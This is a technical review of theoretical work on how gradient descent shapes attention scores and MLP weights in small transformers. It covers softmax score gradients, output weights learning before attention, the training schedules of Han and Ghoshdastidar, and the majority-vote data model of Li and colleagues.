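# How gradient descent shapes attention and MLP weights to learn label-determining patterns in transformers

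## Attention, MLP neurons and label-determining patterns

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a set of vectors, called tokens, and mixes them using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, where a token stands for a word or a piece of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied almost the same network to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token.

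Suppose a classifier of this second sort is trained on an image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches 32 pixels wide. This gives 49 tokens. A bird covers six of them and leaves fill the rest. The training data include the label "bird" but not the bird's location, so the weights are adjusted using only the error in the predicted label, over many images. Even so, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their trained models attended to the regions relevant to the classification, and they illustrated this with example attention maps. Theorists have begun to work out, for small models, how gradient descent uses the label error to direct attention to the right patches and to make individual neurons respond to what those patches show.

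### A transformer with one layer

Most of the theory concerns the smallest network that has an attention step followed by a layer of ordinary hidden units. The tokens of one example are $x_1, \dots, x_L$, each a list of $d$ numbers, and they form the columns of the matrix $X$.

Attention multiplies each token by three weight matrices. The results are the token's query, $W_Q x$, its key, $W_K x$, and its value, $W_V x$. For a pair of tokens $l$ and $s$, the attention score is the inner product of the query of $l$ with the key of $s$, which is large when those two vectors are long and point the same way. A function called softmax then converts the $L$ scores belonging to one query, $z_1, \dots, z_L$, into positive shares that sum to one:

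$$p_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_L}}.$$

These shares are the attention weights. The output of attention for token $l$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

Because of the exponential, modest differences in score make large differences in weight. If all 49 patches have equal scores, the six bird patches together hold 12% of the attention. They hold 74% if their scores are 3 higher than the others, and 98% if their scores are 6 higher.

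The mixture of values then enters a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in these small models is one layer of $m$ hidden units, or neurons, followed by a weighted sum. Each neuron computes the inner product of its incoming weight vector with the mixture, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max\{x, 0\}$, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's outgoing weight determines how strongly, and in which direction, its output moves the prediction.

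Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, write the whole network, with a single attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices), as

$$F(X) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_{(l)}^{\top}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( W_O W_V X \,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left( X^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q x_l \right) \right).$$

The softmax term gives the attention weights for query $l$, and multiplying $W_V X$ by it gives the weighted average of the values. Each row of $W_O$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the vector $a_{(l)}$ holds the outgoing weights at position $l$. Averaging over all positions gives a single number, whose sign is the predicted class, $+1$ or $-1$.

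In the formula above, $W_O$ is the hidden-layer matrix of the MLP, which can mislead readers who know the standard notation. In Vaswani and colleagues, $W^O$ is the attention matrix that projects the joined outputs of the heads back to the width of the model. The formula above omits that projection. *Learning on Transformers is Provable Low-Rank and Sparse* (2024) and *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also use $W_O$ for the MLP matrix, so a statement in these papers that the rows of $W_O$ grow towards some pattern is about MLP neurons.

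### The loss and the gradient step

Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, the loss. Two losses recur in this literature. For a true label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ they are

$$\text{squared: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F(X) - y\right)^2, \qquad \text{hinge: } \max\{1 - y\,F(X),\, 0\}.$$

The hinge and squared losses differ in how they treat an example that the model already classifies well. When $y = +1$, an output of 0.3 has the right sign but gives a hinge loss of 0.7 and a squared loss of about 0.25. An output of 2 gives zero hinge loss, so the example stops influencing the weights, but its squared loss is 0.5, so training with that loss pulls the output back towards 1.

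The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to every weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, usually averaging over a batch of $B$ examples:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{n \in \text{batch}} \nabla_W\, \ell(X^n, y^n),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the step size. Every matrix follows this one rule, but the gradients are not independent of each other. The query and key matrices affect the prediction only through the values and the MLP that come after them, so the gradient they receive depends on the current state of those later weights. ReLU has an effect here as well, since a neuron that outputs zero for a mixture gets no gradient from that mixture.

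Papers differ in which matrices they train, which matters when comparing their results. Li and colleagues update $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. They draw the outgoing weights $a$ at random from $+1/\sqrt{m}$ and $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and keep them fixed. This is common in neural network theory, and the remaining problem is still non-convex and hard. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, merge the query and key matrices into one and hold the value matrix fixed, which isolates the learning of attention. They say the merger reflects the limits of their theoretical framework.

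Initialization also differs. Li and colleagues initialize $W_O$ randomly, but they take the query, key and value matrices from an initial model that already maps different patterns to nearly perpendicular directions. This gives training a considerable advantage over starting with all weights random.

### Tokens as noisy copies of a few patterns

To prove that attention concentrates on the tokens that determine the label, theorists need to know which tokens those are, and real photographs don't come with that information. They therefore define artificial data in which the label-determining tokens are known by construction. The simplest version, from Li and colleagues, works as follows.

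The patterns are $M$ distinct vectors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_M$. Every token is a noisy copy of one of them, at a distance of at most $\tau$ from it. The noise level $\tau$ is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between any two patterns, so it is always clear which pattern a token copies. Only $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the label-determining patterns, affect an example's label, which is decided by majority vote. The label is $+1$ if the example contains more copies of $\mu_1$ than of $\mu_2$, and $-1$ if it contains more copies of $\mu_2$.

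In an example labelled $+1$, the copies of $\mu_1$ are label-relevant tokens, the copies of $\mu_2$ are confusion tokens, and copies of the remaining patterns are label-irrelevant. Li and colleagues count confusion tokens among the irrelevant ones, but the distinction matters because a confusion token pushes the prediction towards the wrong label, while other irrelevant tokens only dilute the average. One of their synthetic experiments has 50 tokens per example and five patterns, with 15 label-relevant, 10 confusion and 25 irrelevant tokens.

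The label determines which tokens are label-relevant and which are confusion tokens. A copy of $\mu_1$ is label-relevant in a positive example and a confusion token in a negative one, so an attention layer that favoured $\mu_1$ in every example would help with half the data and hurt with the other half.

In the same experiment, equal attention weights produce a mixture containing $\mu_1$ with weight 0.3 and $\mu_2$ with weight 0.2, so the evidence for the correct label is the difference, 0.1. If attention dropped all the irrelevant tokens and kept the rest in proportion, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the difference would double to 0.2. To bring the difference close to 1, attention would also have to move away from the confusion tokens. Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent concentrates attention on the label-relevant tokens in this model.

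Other papers construct their data differently. In their 2024 paper on in-context learning, for instance, Li and colleagues build each input vector as the sum of a relevant pattern and a scaled irrelevant one. In real data, a pattern such as foliage may correlate with the label "bird" without determining it, which the voting rule does not account for.

### Expressing, learning and generalising

Claims about what a transformer "can do" conflate three separate questions: whether any setting of the weights solves the task, whether gradient descent reaches such a setting from a given starting point, and whether weights that fit the training examples also work on new ones.

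A transformer can express the majority vote with uniform attention. If every token has the same attention weight and the patterns are perpendicular to each other, one neuron aligned with $\mu_1$ with a positive outgoing weight and another aligned with $\mu_2$ with a negative outgoing weight produce an output of the correct sign, apart from the noise. The network can therefore classify correctly without concentrating attention, so if attention does concentrate, the explanation has to come from training.

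In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) answer all three questions for a task in which attention does have to be selective. Each input is a string of random length over an alphabet of $d$ symbols, and the label is $+1$ if the string contains a particular symbol $s$, which the learner isn't told. Their model has no hidden layer. The only query comes from a special classification token, so the query and key matrices reduce to a vector $\alpha$ with one attention score per symbol. Everything after attention reduces to a vector $\beta$ with one output weight per symbol. The prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1.

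One simple solution gives $s$ an output weight of 2 and all other symbols an output weight of 0, and makes the score of $s$ exceed every other score by $\ln(4d/\varepsilon^2)$. If $s$ occurs, it receives nearly all the attention and the output is close to $2 - 1 = +1$; otherwise the output is $0 - 1 = -1$. The average squared loss is then at most $\varepsilon$. For an alphabet of 50 symbols and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the required gap in score is about 14.5. Equal attention would fail because a single $s$ in a string of 100 symbols would receive only a hundredth of the attention.

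Whether training finds this solution depends on the order in which attention and the output weights are updated. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if attention starts out uniform, takes one gradient step, and then stays fixed while the output weights train, the loss stays above a fixed constant for at least one target symbol, even with the best possible output weights. If the output weights take one step first, then attention takes one step, and then the output weights train further, the loss falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ for every target symbol. The network and the data are the same in both cases, so the first order fails even though the network can represent the solution.

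They also show that training one part alone fails, but for a different reason. For any attention scores fixed in advance, there is some target symbol that no output weights can handle, and the same is true if the output weights are fixed and the attention scores are trained. No training method can overcome this, because a network with one part frozen cannot express the solution for every target.

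Those results use the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible strings, so they don't address the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. A further result shows that finite data can bring the expected loss on new strings down to $\varepsilon$ with high probability. A number of examples proportional to $d \ln d$ is enough for the first two phases, and a fresh batch of size proportional to $(\ln d)/\varepsilon$ is enough for the third. Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether this many examples are necessary.

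Other results also show that the three questions can have different answers. Wu and Cao study predicting a label by majority vote among the $K$ nearest examples in the prompt. They prove that their one-layer transformer cannot express this rule in a single pass when $K$ is odd and at least three. It can if it first generates intermediate steps (a chain of thought), and in a stylised setting gradient descent recovers that construction. For parity, the task of deciding whether an unknown subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, the obstacle is learning. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that Gaussian elimination solves the task from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits, so the data contain enough information. The paper nevertheless proves a hardness result for models that learn from averaged gradients without supervision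 of the intermediate steps. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work by Edelman and co-authors showed that one attention head can represent a function of a few inputs and bounded the gap between training and test loss, but did not discuss which algorithm would reach a good solution.

### Why one layer and synthetic patterns

The original transformer had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, with eight heads per attention layer, residual connections (which add each block's input to its output) and layer normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues trained it with Adam, an optimiser more elaborate than the plain step above. The one-layer formula includes none of this. Li and colleagues say they simplified to avoid unnecessary complications in analysing self-attention, which they consider the critical component.

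In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, and that the equations are explicit. Training is still hard to analyze because the weights interact in a very large number of dimensions, on data that nobody can describe simply. They argue for small solvable models by analogy with physics, where the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom give intuition for much broader classes of system. They concede that each current nonlinear toy model captures only part of the dynamics and that no unified framework has emerged.

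Models with patterns and a softmax are hard to solve because their hidden representations change during training. An easier kind of theory treats the network as linear in its weights around their starting values. It allows exact predictions, and certain very wide networks do behave this way. But hidden representations barely change in that regime, so the theory cannot explain how a neuron comes to respond to a bird.

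*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) surveys earlier work on how softmax attention trains and finds that almost all of it studies single-layer models. It identifies two multilayer exceptions, but both train their attention layers one at a time, so they do not cover what happens when layers change together.

Experiments can go somewhat further than the proofs. Li and colleagues replaced a square in photographs of plants with small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, and trained a transformer with five blocks on them. About two-thirds of the tokens then carried the object and the rest were background, roughly matching the label-relevant and label-irrelevant tokens in the data model. They measured test accuracy on these images as they removed background patches. This is a less direct check than their synthetic runs, in which they could add up the attention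 weights on the label-relevant tokens during training.

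## How the gradient moves attention, and why the output weights usually learn first

A gradient descent step changes the attention scores, and softmax turns the new scores into new attention weights. The size and direction of each score change depend on the output weights, so the output weights usually have to learn something before attention can move in a useful direction.

### The gradient of an attention score

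Take one example and one query. Let $z_j$ be the attention score of token $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight, and $v_j$ the output that the model would give if token $j$ held all the attention. When everything after attention is linear, the prediction is a weighted average of these contributions:

$$f = \sum_k a_k v_k.$$

Raising $z_j$ increases $a_j$ and, because the weights sum to one, takes attention from every other token in proportion to what that token holds. Differentiating the softmax gives

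$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \neq j).$$

Multiplying each derivative by the matching contribution and adding them up gives $\partial f/\partial z_j = a_j(v_j - f)$. By the chain rule, a descent step of size $\eta$ on the loss $\ell$ changes the score by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,\frac{d\ell}{df}\;a_j\Big(v_j - \sum_k a_k v_k\Big).$$

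Han and Ghoshdastidar derive the same expression for their model, with the tokens grouped by symbol.

If the output is too low, $d\ell/df$ is negative, so scores rise for tokens that contribute more than the current average and fall for tokens that contribute less. If the output is too high, these changes reverse. Each change is proportional to $a_j$, so the score of a token with little attention changes slowly, whatever the token contributes. The changes sum to zero across tokens.

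Suppose that an example has four tokens, each with an attention weight of 0.25. Only the first is label-relevant, and the current output weights give the contributions $v = (0.4, 0, 0, 0)$. The target is 1 and the loss is squared. The output is then 0.1, so $d\ell/df = 0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. The first token contributes 0.3 more than the average and the others 0.1 less, which gives

$$\Delta z_1 = 0.9 \times 0.25 \times 0.3\,\eta = 0.0675\,\eta, \qquad \Delta z_2 = \Delta z_3 = \Delta z_4 = -0.0225\,\eta.$$

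With $\eta = 10$, the first score ends up 0.9 above the others, and its attention weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.45. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.18 with no change in the output weights. The next step would raise the first score by more, about $0.081\,\eta$, because the token now gets more attention. But once the first token has 95% of the attention, its score rises by only $0.012\,\eta$ per step, because the average is then almost equal to $v_1$.

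If a layer of ReLU neurons follows attention, the result keeps the same form, but $v_j$ is now the effect on the output of adding a little of token $j$'s value to the current mixture. Only the neurons that are active on the mixture contribute to this effect.

The scores are computed from query and key matrices that all examples share, so a pattern's score changes by the sum of the changes from the individual examples. This sum is exact if the patterns are perpendicular unit vectors and a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices. If the two matrices train separately, the gradient of each contains the other as a factor, so small starting values slow attention's learning further.

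### Output weights can learn under uniform attention

If all four contributions are zero, the error is at its largest, with $d\ell/df = -1$, but $v_j - f$ is zero for every token, so no score changes. The scores also stay the same if all four contributions are 0.4, because shifting attention between tokens with equal contributions doesn't change the output.

The output weights don't have this problem. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $v_j$ is $a_j$, so a step on the output weights changes $v_j$ by $-\eta\,(d\ell/df)\,a_j$. In the four-token example with zero contributions, that is $0.25\,\eta$ for each token. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so an example with any error gives a gradient to the contributions of its tokens.

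A single example raises all four contributions equally, so attention still has no gradient. The differences come from averaging over many examples. Suppose a bird pattern occurs only in positive examples, while a leaf pattern occurs equally often in both classes. Positive and negative examples push the leaf's output weight in opposite directions and roughly cancel, while the pushes on the bird's output weight add up. This can all happen while attention is uniform. Once the bird pattern contributes more than the leaves do, the attention gradient is no longer zero, and it moves attention toward the bird.

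Networks normally start from small random weights rather than zero, so attention gets some gradient immediately, but that gradient may point the wrong way. If the starting contributions in the example are $(-0.4, 0, 0, 0)$, the first score changes by $-0.0825\,\eta$, and attention shifts away from the only label-relevant token.

### Word translation before attention

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argued for this order in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, using translation models and text classifiers. These models are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which read words one after another) with an added softmax attention layer, not transformers. For each input position, they measured the probability that the network would assign to the correct output word if all its attention went to that position. They call this the model's knowledge to translate individual words,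 and it plays the role of $v_j$ above.

To find out how a network could acquire this knowledge without attention, they analysed a simplified model with uniform attention and a linear output layer. In the limit of very wide word vectors, the link from input word $i$ to output word $o$ starts to grow at a rate proportional to

$$C_{i,o} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o'} C_{i,o'},$$

where $|\mathcal{O}|$ is the number of output words. The count $C_{i,o}$ goes up by $1/L$ every time $i$ and $o$ occur in the same sentence pair, with $L$ the length of the input. Words that often occur together therefore become linked first. IBM Model 1, a statistical translation method from 1993, starts from the same table of counts.

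They then compared normally trained networks with networks whose attention they had frozen at uniform. In 53% of IMDB film reviews, the position with the most attention in the normal network ranked in the top 5% by the frozen network's word knowledge, against 5% expected by chance. The figure was 65% for newsgroup posts but only 20% for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, against 8% expected by chance. These figures are peaks, since agreement rises and then falls during training.

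In the opposite test, they froze a randomly initialised classifier and trained only the attention layer. The resulting attention agreed with normal attention on 9% of the IMDB reviews and 14% of the treebank sentences. The asymmetry is large for IMDB and much smaller for the treebank.

The most direct test used a training set built to make word knowledge unavailable. The task was to copy the input, and every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, so each input word occurred equally often with each output word. Over 20 random seeds, the network sometimes failed to learn to copy, and learning was slower overall. When each input instead contained 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60, the network learned the task every time. Snell and colleagues had predicted the failures from their account.

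Whether a network failed depended on its starting weights. Snell and colleagues sorted attention heads by whether a network with only that head learned the copying task, then combined eight heads in one network. The network usually failed if all eight heads had failed alone, but it usually learned if one of them had succeeded alone. A single head can represent copying, so the extra heads helped by making it more likely that at least one had good starting weights. This fits the gradient formula, in which random differences between contributions can start to shift attention even when the averages over the data are uninformative.

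Word knowledge does not always lead to correct attention, either. In another task, the network had to output 40 words in a fixed but scrambled order. It always failed, even though its word knowledge under uniform attention was exactly the same as for copying, which it mastered within 300 iterations. Snell and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs' built-in tendency to attend to positions in order.

They also give a counterexample to the idea that attention should go to the most informative single word. Three words contribute the values $(0,0,0)$, $(0,-10,5)$ and $(0,5,-10)$ to three possible outputs, of which the first is correct. Alone, the first word gives the correct output a probability of one third, and each of the others gives it less than 1%. An equal mixture of the second and third gives it 86%, because each word's $-10$ outweighs the other's $5$. The gradient formula handles this case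 correctly because it measures what each token adds to the current mixture, not how well the token does alone.

### The incentive to focus

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) measured how much a model gains from better attention at different points in training. In their task, each input has $m$ segments, and only one, the foreground, determines the label. One network scores the segments and another classifies their weighted average. They defined the focus improvement incentive as the expected fall in loss for a small increase in the foreground's attention weight $\alpha$, with the classifier held fixed.

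They trained classifiers at several fixed values of $\alpha$, splitting the remaining attention equally among the other segments. Their data included sets of five CIFAR-10 pictures, with a car, plane or bird as the foreground. After moderate training, the incentive fell as $\alpha$ rose and was negligible near $\alpha = 1$. A classifier can learn to compensate for a diluted average, and once its loss is close to zero, sharper attention can reduce it little further. When they trained both networks together on 10,000 such examples, accuracy reached 75.3%, but the model put a high weight on the foreground and also gave the correct class a high probability in only 37.1% of test cases.

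For a linear version of the task, Vashisht and Ramaswamy solved the joint training exactly under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. There are $C$ classes, each with one foreground pattern perpendicular to the others and to the background, and both networks start from zero. Two numbers then describe the whole model. The size of the classifier's weights is $\mu$, and the foreground's lead in attention score is $\nu$, so that $\alpha = e^{\nu}/(e^{\nu} + m - 1)$. They change at the rates

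$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{e^{\alpha\mu} + C - 1}, \qquad \frac{d\nu}{dt} = \frac{(C-1)\,\mu\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{C\,(e^{\alpha\mu} + C - 1)}.$$

At the start $\mu = 0$, so attention does not move at all, while the classifier grows at a rate of $1/(mC)$. Dividing the second equation by the first shows how the two are related throughout:

$$\frac{d\nu}{d\mu} = \frac{C-1}{C}\,\mu\,(1-\alpha).$$

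Early on, $\mu$ grows in proportion to time and $\nu$ in proportion to time squared. With 20 classes and 20 segments, attention grows more slowly than the classifier until $\mu$ reaches about 1.15. By then the foreground's attention weight $\alpha$ has risen only from 5% to about 9%. After that, attention grows faster than the classifier until $\alpha$ gets close to 1 and the factor $1-\alpha$ slows it again.

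### The first stage of joint training

Starting from zero makes the delay unavoidable in that model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* that the delay can also occur from a random start, with the query, key, value and hidden-layer matrices all training at once.

The task is to tell whether two target words both occur in a text. Half the examples contain both. The other half is split equally among texts with only the first target word, only the second, and neither. Every text also contains one common word, like "the". The remaining words are random, and each occurs only once in the training set. The MLP is linear, so each word has a single contribution to the output, as in the formula for $f$.

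In a short first phase, the contributions of the two target words become clearly positive and that of the common word becomes clearly negative. The model then classifies every training example correctly, although the attention scores have hardly changed. The loss is still large because the margins are small. In the second phase, the attention score between the two target words rises, and the score between either target word and the common word falls. The output weights also keep growing, and the training and test losses approach zero.

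The model learns the common word late in the first phase, for the same reason as the leaf pattern. The word occurs in both positive and negative examples, so at first its gradients nearly cancel. The target words' contributions grow straight away, which pushes texts with only one of them towards the wrong label and raises their loss. The errors on these texts then outweigh those on the positive examples and make the common word's contribution negative, so it acts as a threshold that two target words can overcome but one cannot. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the loss on texts with one target word rose and then fell in this way.

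In this task, attention widened the margins but was not needed to classify the training examples. The theorem also requires particular starting sizes for the weights, a wide network, and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square of the text length, so it does not show that the weights learn in the same order from every random start.

In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025), the output weights lead for a much shorter time. One task, even pairs, is to determine whether the substrings "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total in a string of a's and b's, which is equivalent to checking whether the first and last symbols match. The query is the last symbol, every combination of symbol and position has its own vector, and all weights start at zero.

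After $t$ early steps of size $\eta$, the output weight for the first position has grown in proportion to $\eta t$. The gaps between attention scores are at least of order $\eta^2 t^2$, before a constant $\lambda$ scales them down. As in the linear model of Vashisht and Ramaswamy, the square arises because attention moves at a rate set by output weights that are still growing. The first position gets ahead because of strings with a single symbol, which always have a positive label. Attention then shifts towards the first symbol when it matches the last one, and away when it doesn't.

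Huang and colleagues stress how quickly attention grows in this phase. In the second phase it barely changes, while the output weights keep growing logarithmically. Attention therefore starts learning after the output weights but finishes before them. It is stable later partly because their training schedule multiplies the attention step size by $\lambda$ at first and then removes the factor. They present this schedule as an approximation of Adam or of a decaying step size.

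Huang and colleagues also studied parity check, in which the model decides whether a string has an even number of b's by generating intermediate steps that each compare two symbols. When they trained on these steps alone, the gradient vanished. Each symbol at each position occurs equally often with both labels, so at zero weights the output weights get no gradient on average. The attention scores get none either, because every symbol's contribution to the output is zero. Adding short strings with even-pairs labels solved the problem, because the single-symbol strings among them give the output weights a direction to grow in.

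### Why attention-first training fails

Both parts train together in all of these models, so the models cannot show whether the order matters. Han and Ghoshdastidar tested this by updating the two parts separately on their string task, the occurrence language, where the label depends on whether the unknown symbol $s$ occurs. Strings have no maximum length. After the first symbol, a string ends at each step with probability $1/(d-1)$, which makes positive and negative strings equally common. The model subtracts 1 from the attention-weighted average of the output weights, so the average should be 2 when $s$ is present and 0 when it is absent.

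Training attention alone fails when the target symbol $s$ happens to have the lowest output weight. If that weight is at least 1, the average is at least 1 on every string, including the negative ones. If the weight is below 1, the average on a negative string is either already at least 1, which is wrong, or below 1, in which case adding $s$ cannot raise it to 2 because the weight of $s$ is also below 1.

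Training the output weights alone fails when the target symbol $s$ has the lowest attention score, because a single $s$ among more than $d$ other symbols then receives at most $1/(d+1)$ of the attention. Only an output weight larger than $d$ could compensate, and such a weight gives a huge error on the rare strings that contain only $s$. With $d$ heads whose attention is fixed, each on a different symbol, training the output weights is enough. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that it is not enough when the number of heads is at most a small multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ and the output weights stay below a certain size. They do not know whether this condition on the weights is necessary.

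The proof for attention-first training uses the score gradient directly. Attention starts uniform, and the output weights start at the same values whichever symbol is the target. The gradients of each possible target's own score add up to zero over the $d$ possible targets, so for at least one target the first step does not raise its score. The changes to all the scores also sum to zero, so the other symbols' scores do not fall in total. In a long string the target then often holds less than $4/d$ of the attention, and the output weights face the same problem as when they train alone. This holds for any step size and any starting output weights, as long as $d$ is at least 9.

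The theorem guarantees failure for at least one target, not all, and the guaranteed loss is only 1/6912. The result's practical importance therefore depends on the experiments.

### The three-phase schedule

All attention scores and output weights start at zero. The schedule that works takes one gradient step on the output weights (phase 1), then one on the attention scores (phase 2), and then trains the output weights until the loss is small (phase 3).

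Before phase 1 the model outputs $-1$ on every string, so negative strings have no error and only positive strings contribute to the gradient. In a positive string, $s$ makes up $2/d$ of the symbols on average, about twice the share of any other symbol. With $d = 50$ and a step size of 20, the output weight of $s$ becomes 0.8 and the others become 0.39.

This difference is enough for phase 2. Because the target contributes more than average, one large step gives it a lead of at least $\ln(8d/\varepsilon)$ in attention score, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired loss. For $d = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lead is at least 10.6. For these values, the theorem requires an attention step size above 25,000 and about 2,260 steps in phase 3. A step size of 500 was enough in the experiments.

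The sample bound for the first two phases is of order $d \ln d$ because the signal in phase 1 is small. The average shares that separate the target from the other symbols are of order $1/d$, and the training set has to be large enough to estimate them accurately for all $d$ symbols at once.

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the schedules on several tasks, with random starting weights, an alphabet of 50 symbols and 12,500 training examples in most cases. In the OR task, the model must detect whether a string contains at least one of two unknown symbols, and in the AND task, whether it contains both. In the bigram task, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predict the symbol that followed it. The table gives mean test accuracy over 50 random seeds.

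| Schedule | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output weights only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three phases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Joint training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

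On the occurrence task, accuracy was 0.76 with an early attention step and 0.86 with no attention step. When attention trained first, the target's attention weight tended to move in the wrong direction, and the output weights then grew far beyond their ideal values. A random start can cause this, as the example with a contribution of $-0.4$ shows. After the first two phases, the model classified every test string correctly, but the training loss was still 0.47. Phase 3 reduced it to about $10^{-5}$.

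### Separate updates and joint training

The success of the three-phase schedule shows that attention can learn the occurrence task in a single step if the output weights have already taken one, and that the two parts do not need to adjust to each other continuously. Joint training may work differently. The failure of the attention-first schedule depends on freezing attention after its one step, but in joint training attention can start in the wrong direction and then move in the right one as the output weights improve.

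Joint training nevertheless follows a similar order. On the occurrence task, Han and Ghoshdastidar tracked the target's attention weight minus the largest weight on any other symbol. The output weights began to separate before this difference moved, and it then reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. Attention lagged in the same way on OR, AND and the bigram task, and Bietti and co-authors had earlier seen this delay in a model that learns to match repeated patterns. Unlike in the schedule, the target's output weight overshoots its final value and then falls while attention is still concentrating, and attention and the output weights converge at the same time. Han and Ghoshdastidar say their analysis cannot explain this behaviour.

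Even pairs fits the schedule less well than the other tasks. In joint training, the output weights led only very briefly, after which attention grew just as fast and levelled off first, in line with what Huang and colleagues had proved. The three-phase schedule still reached an accuracy of 1.00, so the task can be solved with a long lead for the output weights, although joint training solves it without one. The training and test sets were the same 2,046 strings, all those of up to ten symbols, so the result concerns optimisation, not generalisation.

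AND was the only task where training the output weights first gave no advantage. Attention-only training reached 0.94 and the three-phase schedule 0.93, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Joint training reached 0.99. One head cannot express AND, so the model had four. A single attention step did not get the heads to attend to different symbols, so the schedules that take one such step on the other tasks took 1,250 here. Joint training reliably produced one head for each target symbol. Under the three-phase schedule, the first head concentrated well on its target, but in many runs the second gave its target little more attention than the other symbols.

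Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some head is likely to favour a target symbol from the start, so its attention gets a useful gradient without the output weights being trained first. This agrees with the formula, which requires the contributions to differ in the right direction but doesn't require training to have produced the difference. It also agrees with the eight-head experiment of Snell and colleagues. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of heads, because the random starting weights were also ten times larger in the AND runs than in the occurrence runs, and the attention-first and three-phase schedules trained attention for many more steps. It is still unknown how many heads attention-only or attention-first training needs to succeed.

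## How attention concentrates on label-relevant tokens

Once the output weights give attention a useful gradient, attention can shift towards the tokens that determine the label. For a single query, the sum of the attention weights on all the label-relevant tokens measures how far attention has shifted. Attention is concentrated when this sum is close to 1.

Suppose that a fraction $\alpha_*$ of the tokens is label-relevant and that their attention scores all exceed the other tokens' scores by the same gap $g$. The total is then

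$$P = \frac{\alpha_* e^{g}}{\alpha_* e^{g} + 1 - \alpha_*}.$$

In an input of 50 tokens, when relevant tokens score 3 higher than the others, their total attention is 0.95 if half of the tokens are relevant but only 0.69 if a tenth are. With a tenth relevant, a total of 0.95 takes a gap of 5.1. For a given gap, the total depends only on the fraction of tokens that are relevant, so 5 relevant tokens out of 50 get the same total as 50 out of 500. If one token is relevant, a total of 0.95 takes a gap of 6.8 in an input of 50 tokens and 9.2 in an input of 500.

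### What the theorem of Li and colleagues assumes

Li and colleagues proved that attention concentrates in their majority-vote model, where the more frequent of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ determines the label. Under their assumptions, some of which are strong, gradient descent reaches zero hinge loss on new examples with probability at least 0.99.

The initial model that supplies the query, key and value matrices must map the $M$ patterns to value vectors within a distance $\sigma$ of $M$ perpendicular unit vectors, where $\sigma$ is at most of order $1/M$. The query and key vectors must also lie within a distance $\delta < 1/2$ of perpendicular unit vectors. For each of the two deciding patterns, the query and key are close to the same unit vector. If all these distances are zero, a copy of $\mu_1$ starts with a score of 1 for other copies of $\mu_1$ and 0 for all other tokens. When a tenth of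 the tokens are copies of $\mu_1$, they receive 23% of its attention before training, compared with 10% under uniform attention.

So the initial model supplies part of the result. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* and call such a warm start infeasible in practice. Li and colleagues consider the bound on $\delta$ a minor requirement because it allows errors comparable in size to the patterns themselves. They add that the condition that queries and keys match only rules out very small initial attention and could be relaxed. In their synthetic experiments, the initial query and key matrices were multiples of the identity, so every pattern matched itself equally well and any preference for the deciding patterns came from training. Still, the theorem describes fine-tuning a pretrained model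 better than it describes training from scratch.

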